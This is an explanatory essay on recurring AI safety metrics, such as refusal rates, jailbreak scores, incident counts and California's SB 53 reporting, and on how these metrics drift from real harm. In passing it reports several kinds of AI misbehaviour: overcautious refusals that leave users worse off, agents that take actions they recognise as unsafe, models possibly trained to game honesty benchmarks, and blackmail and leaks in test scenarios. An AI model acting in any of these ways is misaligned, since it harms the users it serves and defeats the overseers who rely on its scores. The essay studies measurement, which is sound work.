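# Recurring safety metrics for AI systems and how they drift from real outcomes

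## What recurring safety metrics are and what they are for

A recurring safety metric is a number about an AI system's safety that a developer, regulator or outside evaluator publishes at regular intervals, using a definition meant to stay the same. Examples include the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses, the share of an AI agent's actions that a monitoring system checks, the distance a self-driving car covers between human takeovers, and the number of reported incidents. These metrics are indicators, which people report as evidence about an outcome that the metrics don't measure directly. The outcome is the harm that the safety work is meant to prevent, or the absence of that harm.

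In May 2025 OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test scores for its models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'*, most of the models scored 0.99 for declining harmful prompts. To measure this, OpenAI sends a model requests for content that its policies forbid, and a program (an "autograder") checks each answer. A score of 0.99 means that about 99 answers in 100 passed.

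A reader may conclude from this score that these models rarely produce forbidden content when somebody asks for it in the way the test prompts do. It does not mean that one ChatGPT conversation in a hundred goes wrong, because this part of the test contains only harmful requests, while real traffic also includes harmless ones. The score also doesn't cover people who disguise what they want. On StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), OpenAI's models scored between 0.23 and 0.85. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.00 on harmful prompts but be useless, so OpenAI also publishes a score for harmless prompts. On these, the best model, o3-mini, scored 0.80 and the others scored between 0.65 and 0.79.

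### From inputs to outcomes

People who evaluate public programmes often describe a project as a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the money, staff and rules; activities are what the organisation does with them; outputs are what those activities directly produce; and outcomes are what changes in the world as a result. AI safety metrics cover all four stages, and much confusion comes from treating a measure of one stage as a measure of another.

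*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) mostly measures inputs. Its indicators record whether a country has safety benchmarks or testing tools, an official channel for incident reports, and reporting rules that cover near misses. A country could have all of these without anyone using them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives percentage grades to the documents in which AI companies describe how they will manage severe risks. One company scored 0% both on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings and on monitoring for new kinds of risk. The grades are based on what a company has promised in writing, so a company that monitored diligently without saying so would also score 0% on monitoring.

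Activity measures come at the next link and record what an organisation did, such as the tests it ran, the actions it screened and the computing power it spent. They include the share of agent actions monitored and the measurements that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published of its own development work in September 2026. OpenAI's 0.99 is an output measure, because it describes how a model produced by the safety work behaves under test.

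Some metrics fall between measuring a model's outputs and measuring real outcomes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a check that estimates how often safety-relevant behaviour occurs in conversations resembling real use. The check used de-identified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to an earlier model, so the mix of requests came from users rather than a test designer. It does not measure what happens after the model answers, such as whether anyone acts on a dangerous instruction.

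Incident counts are the closest of these metrics to real outcomes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a count is still an indicator, because it includes only events that somebody noticed and chose to count, and some of those may have hurt nobody.

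The further a metric is from the outcome, the more assumptions are needed to connect the two. A rule on testing reduces harm only if the firm runs the tests, the results change the model or its release, the tested behaviour carries over into use, and that behaviour is what causes the harm. Metrics for the earlier steps are quick and cheap to collect, but they can improve for years while the outcome stays the same.

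### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety managers also sort indicators by timing. Leading indicators change before harm occurs, so they can serve as warnings, while lagging indicators count harm that has already happened. A drop in a model's jailbreak-resistance score would be a leading indicator if attackers later exploited the same weakness against real users. A count of people injured is a lagging indicator.

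To count as a leading indicator, a metric must change before harm does with some regularity, and someone must have checked that it does. Publishing it early is not enough. Many pre-release test scores are called leading indicators only because it seems plausible that they predict harm. Lagging indicators, which count harms that have already happened, are clearly relevant, but they arrive late, and for the worst harms they arrive too late to be useful.

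Near misses fall in between, since they are real events that did not lead to harm. The uses of an incident count depend heavily on whether it includes them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) directs a state emergency office to set up a mechanism for developers and the public to report "critical safety incidents", according to the legislative analysis of *SB 53* (2025). A California Assembly committee analysis lists an amendment that narrowed certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. In those categories, the count excludes a disaster that an engineer averts at the last minute, which makes it a purely lagging metric. By contrast, California's disengagement reports count the times automated driving ended during road tests, most of which harmed nobody.

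### Why fix a metric at all

Fixing a metric's definition means using the same prompts, grader and pass mark each time, so that a change in the score points to a change in the system. Developers do change these terms, and not always openly. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, quotes an earlier version in which one developer's criterion for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty benchmark. If a firm announces in two successive years that its model met the threshold, readers need the wording of both thresholds to tell whether the model improved or the firm loosened the threshold.

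The model being tested also has to stay the same, or at least have a name that refers to only one model. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that seven of nine AI providers publish quantitative safety metrics and six compare successive versions, but none offers a public way to tie the results to the model customers are using. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for instance, pointed to a succession of different systems over nineteen months, and Google documents one of its model names as always leading to the latest stable version. A related dispute arose over OpenAI's o1 model. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reported that the company's head of safety systems said it had run its preparedness evaluations on near-final versions, and that the later changes were too minor to require new ones. He may well have been right, but outsiders had no way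 to check the size of the changes.

Repeating a measurement on known dates turns single scores into a trend. It also stops the publisher from choosing when to report, so a firm that reports every quarter has to report the bad quarters. Commitments to a schedule vary widely. A framework text in *Silent Revision*, recognisably Anthropic's, requires a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. According to a footnote, the company used calendar time as a proxy because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes another company's evaluation cycle as "To be determined later depending on their future capabilities".

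Standardisation means that different firms follow the same procedure, and without it their scores cannot be compared. Two companies can each report 0.99 for refusals using different prompts, graders and policies, so the matching scores do not show that their models perform equally well. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, which at least meant that a rival chose the questions instead of the developer.

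OpenAI uses fixed tests to compare generations of models, catch regressions and check that a repair worked, according to the summary of its *How we measure alignment* (2026) in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. Repeated tests cover only known risks in selected settings, according to the same summary. Governments value recurring metrics for evidence and accountability. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. Such verification is far easier when a metric's definition stays the same from year to year.

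### Drift

A metric drifts when its relation to the outcome it stands for weakens over time, while its definition stays the same. Drift is different from a change in the model's performance, which the metric is meant to detect.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives an example of a simple change in performance between two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from August 15 and October 3, 2025. On SimpleQA, a test of about four thousand short factual questions, the rate of hallucination (confidently stated falsehood) rose from 0.49 to 0.52. If both versions answered all the questions, each rate has a standard error of about 0.008, so the model probably did get slightly worse at this test. Nothing in the comparison suggests that what the test measures changed in those seven weeks.

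For drift, consider an invented case. A model passes 99% of ordinary harmful requests and 50% of jailbreaks. Write *q* for the share of harmful requests in real use that arrive as jailbreaks. The share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer is then

(1 − *q*) × 0.01 + *q* × 0.50.

With *q* at 1%, the failure rate is about 1.5%. If jailbreak recipes spread and *q* rises to 10%, the failure rate is 5.9%. The model, the test and the definition haven't changed, and the published refusal score is still 0.99. A reader who took that score to mean a failure rate of about 1.5% would now underestimate the rate by a factor of about four.

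Changes in the product can also cause drift. OpenAI runs its hallucination tests without web search and expects that search would improve some of the results. The more people use the product with search on, the less the offline score reflects the errors they encounter. Publishers of a metric can also cause drift when they start optimizing for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

When a publisher changes the test, it creates a break in the series, which is different from drift or a change in performance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that scores from earlier system cards (the safety documents that accompany a model's release) are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Readers can see such a break if the publisher announces it, but they can detect drift only with evidence from outside the metric.

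### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) is one of the clearest attempts by a developer to publish safety scores as a continuing series. System cards describe a model at launch, whereas OpenAI promised to use the hub to "share metrics on an ongoing basis". The hub opened with four families of tests, all on text.

In its disallowed-content tests, OpenAI calls the two scores described above "not_unsafe" (the answer contained nothing its policy forbids) and "not_overrefuse" (the model complied with a harmless request). It runs a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set, with separate figures for the more severe categories.

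There are two collections of jailbreaks, StrongReject and a set written by human testers. The StrongReject score, "goodness@0.1", is the model's safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, so it is close to a worst case and doesn't measure safety against typical attacks. The human-written attacks were much easier to resist, with scores from 0.90 to 1.00 according to eWeek.

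Hallucination tests use SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA consists of questions about people that can be answered from public facts. Each test gives an accuracy and a hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's models ranged from 0.09 to 0.59 in accuracy and from 0.41 to 0.86 in hallucination rate.

The last family tests whether a model follows the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's ranking of the messages a model receives. System messages rank highest, followed by messages from the developer building a product, then the user's. Each test puts two messages in conflict, and the model passes if it follows the higher-ranked one. Scores varied widely here, from 0.15 to 0.77 when a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's.

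OpenAI described the hub as a "snapshot" that shows a subset of its tests. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* noted as a limitation that the company runs the tests and chooses which results to show.

OpenAI said it would update the hub "periodically", and Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) reported that updates would coincide with major model updates. The record since then is patchy. In October 2025, OpenAI still listed the hub among its safety measures in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). One copy of the page saved in February 2026 is dated May 14, 2025, though a copy can lag behind the original. A tutorial by xinli95, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, mentions a newer set of "Production Benchmarks" and a revised SimpleQA. Neither was in the launch text,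 so OpenAI seems to have revised the hub at least once.

By August 2026, OpenAI's safety page was sending readers to a different "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas, a service that logs changes to company web pages. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards as models come out, without stating an update schedule. The selection of tests has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) still covered disallowed content and jailbreaks, and had sections on images, simulated mental-health conversations, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) and health questions. OpenAI still publishes many safety scores, arguably better ones, but they appear in release documents rather than in the steady series that the original hub seemed to offer. OpenAI had a reason to move on, because its standard disallowed-content test had become "relatively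 saturated", according to the GPT-5 system card, with recent models scoring almost perfectly.

### Metrics in use in 2026

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to the office in writing. The law prescribes no common measurement, and companies may report on different schedules. The summaries go to the office and not to the public, so they help a regulator hold a firm to account but don't help outsiders compare firms.

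OpenAI began a different kind of voluntary series in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months. OpenAI chose which cases to write up, so a higher count in a later batch might reflect worse models, better detection or greater candour.

| Metric | Publisher | Interval | Place in the chain |
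|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of testing tools, incident channels and near-miss rules, by country | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | 2026 edition | Input |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Large developers, to the Californian state | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Activity |
| Disallowed-content and jailbreak scores | OpenAI | With model releases | Output; leading, if it predicts harm |
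| Estimated rate of unsafe behaviour on realistic traffic | OpenAI | Before release; piloted with GPT-5.4 Thinking | Between output and outcome |
| Misalignment reports | OpenAI | First batch covered six months | Incidents, with or without harm |
| Critical safety incidents | Developers and the public, to the Californian state | As they occur | Outcome; lagging where harm is required |

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) dates to July 14, 2026. The body would be modelled on the financial industry's self-regulator. It would update its evaluations regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace outdated or saturated benchmarks. In time it would also write tests that developers never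 see in advance. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

Under this plan, the tests would change every quarter. All developers would face the same set, so the plan would work well for comparing firms within a quarter. It would be worse for tracking trends, because a drop from 0.90 in spring to 0.80 in summer could mean a less safe model or a harder test. The body could estimate how much of the difference came from the test by running the old and new tests on the same models for a quarter, but that would mean doing part of the work twice.

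## Measuring safety without a defined objective

Nobody can show that an indicator has drifted from the outcome it stands for without first saying what that outcome is. The invented case in which jailbreaks spread counted as drift only because the outcome was defined in advance as unsafe answers to harmful requests in real use. If the developer had claimed only that its model was "safe", it could have told a critic who pointed to the jailbreaks that the score was never meant to measure them. It could have said the same about self-harm, fraud or hacking, and neither side could have produced a figure that settled the dispute.

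When nobody has recorded the outcome, the indicator tends to take its place. Readers want to know whether a model is safe but have only its refusal score, and after a few rounds of reporting "safer" comes to mean "scored higher". *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the same substitution in software that scores people. It warns that people often treat a measurement of something abstract as if it were direct and free of error, and that the measurement then replaces the thing itself. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest.

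Some American health programmes choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each one will cost, on the assumption that the costliest patients have the greatest needs. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Obermeyer and colleagues compared these predictions with patients' actual health. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because people with poorer access to care run up lower bills. The researchers could find this fault because "need" meant something other than cost and could be measured separately. If the programmes had defined need as cost, cost would have been a perfect measure of need by definition, and nobody could have shown that it was wrong.

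Once a developer states a goal, someone still has to check whether the metric tracks it. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* describes how Facebook rebuilt its news feed around users' well-being. The company asked a survey panel which interactions they found meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and ranked posts accordingly. Facebook estimated that related changes to its video product cut the time people spent on the site by about 5%. It published nothing on whether well-being improved, so outsiders can't tell whether the indicator tracked the goal.

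### From concept to score

Social scientists use the word "construct" for a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, socioeconomic status or safety. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue for separating the construct from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into a number. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later divided the path from construct to number into four levels, adapting a framework Adcock and Collier published in 2001.

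Measurement starts with a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a word. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things they can observe. From the definition, they build instruments such as prompts, classifiers, instructions for human raters and scoring rules, then apply them to a sample of data to get measurements.

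Wallach and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that writes text demeaning to social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematize it, they narrow it to certain groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and certain patterns of language, such as likening a group to animals or to a disease. They define a count for each pattern and add the counts up. They wait until after these steps to ask whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers would do the counting best.

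Defining what to measure is the step evaluators most often skip. One result is that people outside the field can't object in time. A disabled reader who knows nothing about classifiers can point out that a definition's list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". If the choice of patterns appears only in the code or the rating instructions, few people outside machine learning will find it.

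When researchers don't define what they are measuring, raters have to supply their own definitions. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models repeat stereotypes, both relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition. Each worker had to decide, for instance, whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and workers who decided differently contributed to the same score.

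Without a defined objective, disagreements between tests are also hard to interpret. If two tests of "safety" rank the same models differently, one may be a bad test, or both may be good tests of different concepts. An explicit definition lets evaluators tell these cases apart. They can check for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same concept give similar results, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different concepts do not. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if several mathematics tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge to some degree. The check most relevant to drift is predictive validity, which means that scores predict some related outcome outside the test. Evaluators can't begin this check until they decide what that outcome is.

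OpenAI's disallowed-content score does fairly well by this standard. The score comes from a set of prompts and an autograder, and the company's content policy defines in writing what counts as disallowed. But the score lacks a broader definition connecting "contains nothing the policy forbids" with the "safety" in the name of the Safety Evaluations Hub.

### One refusal rate under three objectives

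"The assistant is safe" could mean that fewer users come to harm, that the assistant breaks its developer's content policy less often, or that it never helps anyone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. All three are reasonable objectives, and a company might well hold all of them at once.

In this invented example, an assistant receives 100,000 requests each month that its policy tells it to refuse. After an update, its refusal rate on these requests rises from 90% to 95%, so it refuses 5,000 more of them. All 5,000 come from people asking how much of an illegal drug is dangerous. Of these people, 1% injure themselves if they get an accurate answer and 2% if they get a refusal. Another 20 of the 100,000 requests come from people who want practical help with a mass-casualty weapon. The assistant helps one of these 20 people each month, both before and after the update.

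| Objective | What to count each month | Before | After | The rise in refusals is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer policy violations | Forbidden answers given | 10,000 | 5,000 | Good news |
| Fewer users harmed | Injuries among the 5,000 people asking about doses | 50 | 100 | Bad news |
| No help with mass-casualty weapons | People helped | 1 | 1 | No news |

If the extra refusals had gone to people looking for ways to hurt themselves, the update might have reduced injuries as well as violations, but the refusal rate would still have been 95%. The refusal rate also barely reflects the weapons objective. If the update had raised the number of people helped with weapons from one to three, the rate would have moved by 0.002 percentage points, too little for readers of a published score to notice.

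Whether a metric drifts also depends on the objective. Suppose that over the next year questions about drug doses make up a growing share of forbidden requests, while the assistant continues to refuse 95% of all forbidden requests. The refusal rate still measures policy violations as well as it did before. But it becomes a worse indicator of harm to users every month, because more and more of the refusals counted as successes leave somebody in danger. Two analysts with the same data could correctly report "no drift" and "serious drift" if the first was concerned with policy violations and the second with harm to users.

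When the objective is compliance with a policy, the developer who writes the policy can change the number of violations by amending it. If it amended the rules to allow questions about doses, violations would fall even if the assistant behaved the same way.

### What two reviews of benchmarks found

Two large reviews suggest how often people who build tests for AI systems define in writing what they are measuring. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, which tasks and scoring it used, and what it claimed.

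Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that several were possible or none was clear; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. So only about 41% of the articles had a definition that most of the field would accept. About half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

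These figures call for some caution. Two reviewers who read the same 46 articles had moderate agreement, with a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or coding and have little to do with safety. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which include most of the recurring metrics in use, so it offers no evidence on whether those tests are better or worse.

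In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 AI safety benchmarks by hand. They recorded which kinds of risk each one covers, how it turns risk into a number, and how it connects that number to the world. They ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, and just two look for failures that nobody had anticipated. Most (79%) reduce safety to the share of trials that pass or fail, so a rude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues call the result a proxy of a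 proxy, because a benchmark turns an idea of safety into prompts and then turns the outputs into a score. Nobody has shown, for instance, that halving a toxicity score halves the harm people suffer.

They propose a partial remedy, which is to multiply a model's failure rate on a type of request by how common that type is in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate and toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on hate. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, hate and toxicity made up 0.14% of queries and self-harm 0.05%. Multiplying each failure rate by its category's share of queries gives about 69 failures per million queries for hate and 11 for self-harm, a sixfold difference. This calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the test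 prompts. It also leaves out severity, and many people would consider 11 failures on self-harm worse than 69 on hate and toxicity.

A demonstration test by the same researchers, on teenagers' mental health, shows how much a safety measurement depends on the objective. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers put the potential harm from the OpenAI model at about 14 times that from the Anthropic model, mainly because they estimate that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the teenagers concerned and Claude 3%. The 12.5% rate is more useful to a parent choosing an app, while a public health agency deciding where to intervene first would want the harm estimate, although it is based on assumed usage rather than observed injuries.

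### Safety scores and general capability

The best-known warning about ill-defined safety metrics is *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many safety tests mostly measured a model's general capability. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher "safety" scores as progress on safety, which the researchers called safetywashing.

To test the idea, they gathered the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests in areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the single direction along which the models' scores differed most, and took each model's position along it as its capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. They then scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between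 capability and each test. This correlation compares two rank orders on a scale from −1 to 1.

Around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise moral considerations. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43 depending on the attack. Safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, had a strong negative correlation, between −0.81 and −0.88. More capable models therefore looked safer by one definition and more dangerous by another.

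Their clearest case concerns calibration, the property of being as confident as one is accurate. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. For answers that are simply right or wrong, and writing *c* for the model's stated confidence and *p* for its actual accuracy at that confidence, the Brier score splits into two parts:

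Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the (*p* − *c*)² term measures calibration. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 70% of the time and always states 70%. Their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.21, so the weaker model looks more than four times worse. Across real language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and calibration of 0.955 when they used the Brier score and 0.20 when they isolated the calibration error, which means the two formulas measured largely different things under the same name.

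A truthfulness score that rises with capability still seems like good news, because users who get fewer falsehoods are better off whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents of some kinds. But they argue that a score any bigger model would improve is poor evidence that a company's safety work achieved something, even if the improvement is real. They also say that a low correlation with capability does not make a test a good one.

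Later work supports the warning but makes the individual correlations look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They are independent researchers who ran each model once per test, and they call their analyses exploratory. Across 21 models, capability, measured by two knowledge tests, correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the group to 40 models. Two of the safety tests appeared to trade off against each other among the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the pattern disappeared with 18 models. In their data, a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

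They also found that the tests were not interchangeable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, where a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels them safe or unsafe. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the agent attempts it and fails, so a weak model can score well.

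R-Judge shows how a scoring rule can smuggle in a definition. Its headline figure, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In the current version, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69.

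That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, all of which can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record, so anyone who ranks models by it is treating false alarms as a minor fault, perhaps without noticing.

Tests may disagree partly because agents don't always act on what they know. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which catalogues 40 benchmarks, notes that in several of them, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. A test of whether agents recognise unsafe actions would then rank models differently from a test of whether they avoid them, even if both tests were flawless.

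### Company claims that nobody can check

Ajeya Cotra made a similar criticism of company statements in September 2026, when many people in the debate about slowing AI development wanted outside evaluators to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR but was writing in a personal capacity, replied in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is little to verify, because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She writes that their statements about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, are too general and imprecise, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

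Some claims pass Cotra's test. The deployment threshold on MASK, the honesty benchmark, was a claim that a rival with access to the model could refute in an afternoon. But that claim covers only the model's performance on MASK. Nobody has written down the further steps needed to conclude that "this model will not deceive its operators about anything that matters", and Cotra adds that companies may have trained their models to do well on such benchmarks.

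As a remedy, she wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for readers to reach their own conclusions. Investigators would propose hypotheses about risk, work out what each would imply in practice, and look for evidence in many different ways, as scientists do in a young field. If she is right, it would be a mistake to demand a finished definition of safety before measuring anything.

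### Measuring first and defining later

The history of the thermometer is a strong argument for measuring something before defining it. Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science, recounts it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Seventeenth-century investigators had instruments that showed one thing to be hotter than another, but no scale or theory of what heat was. They looked for fixed points, argued over which to use, and discovered that water does not always boil at the same temperature. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, did not propose a definition of temperature independent of any particular substance until 1848, after people had been using thermometers for some two centuries. Each generation had used the imperfect instruments it inherited to build better ones.

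Measurement theorists accept much of this. Wallach and colleagues note that evaluators often have to go back and forth between definition and instrument, because trying to build the instrument exposes problems in the definition. Yu and colleagues think nobody can fully specify safety requirements in advance. But the comparison with thermometry holds only if safety metrics share several advantages that thermometry had.

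People could feel heat before they could measure it, so they could roughly check each new thermometer against what they felt. A safety metric has a similar check only if someone compares it with observed harm. Thermometer makers also found fixed points, such as the temperature at which water freezes, that were the same in every laboratory. It is hard to think of a fixed point for safety in general. A model too weak to help with a weapon is a plausible zero for that danger, but it may still give terrible medical advice. Fixed points seem possible only for narrower properties, so using them still requires choosing an objective.

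Independent safety tests also have to agree with each other. Wang and colleagues found one promising pair. After they adjusted for capability, scores on AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, across 19 models. The uncertainty range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so one would hope to see this agreement early on, but it doesn't show that tests of other aspects of safety agree.

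The comparison between safety metrics and early thermometers is weakest for recurring metrics. Thermometry advanced because people kept correcting and discarding their scales, but recurring metrics are appealing because they stay the same. A publisher that defends a vague indicator as an early thermometer has to be willing to change it when better evidence arrives, even though the change breaks the series. Developers can also train a model to score well on a safety metric, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring the temperature of water.

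Vagueness can also be defended on political grounds, because people who could never agree on a definition can often agree on a word, and a law or an industry pledge may need support from all of them. The Partnership on AI post gives the example of "diverse" news recommendations, which many people want although they share no definition of diversity. But a shared word can hide disagreement, as "fair" did in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists called the program unfair after finding that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that it was fair because a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then showed that a program like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach observe that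 this seemingly statistical dispute was really about values.

A shared goal can therefore stay vague as long as the indicators under it are specific. Jacobs and Wallach hold that a contested concept can be measured if researchers state which understanding of it they are measuring. A company could leave "safe" undefined in its charter and still state next to its refusal rate that the figure is evidence about violations of its content policy as of a given date. Supporters of the charter would lose nothing, and readers concerned about injuries or weapons would know to look for a different metric.

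## Measuring activity because harm is rare or delayed

A developer that has stated exactly which harm it wants to prevent may still be unable to count it. The worst harms are so rare that a developer can go years without one even if its precautions don't work, and other harms stay hidden for months. Regulators, customers and the developer's own managers want figures sooner, so evaluators often count daily activity, such as tests run and actions screened, and report the counts as evidence about the harm.

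### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has run *n* times without causing harm. Write *p* for the chance of harm on each run, and assume that this chance never changes and that one run doesn't affect another. The probability of *n* harmless runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest value of *p* that fits the record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the value at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

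(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no events occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A chatbot that gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations could still have a long-run rate of one in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, since the bound is not an estimate. A single dangerous answer would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

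Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are reliable. Both worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and they used human drivers as the benchmark. By RAND's figures, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, when Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That works out at about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover

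3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

Less serious harms are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matched that rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Paddock told Automotive Fleet that the most autonomous miles any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million, over several years. If nobody had died in those miles, the record would still have been consistent with any fatality rate from zero to about 230 per 100 million miles, which is more than 200 times the human rate.

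Estimating a fatality rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. The random error in a count of *k* deaths is about √*k*, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to reach that number. All these calculations also assume that the car stays the same, so the earlier miles may not count after a major software update.

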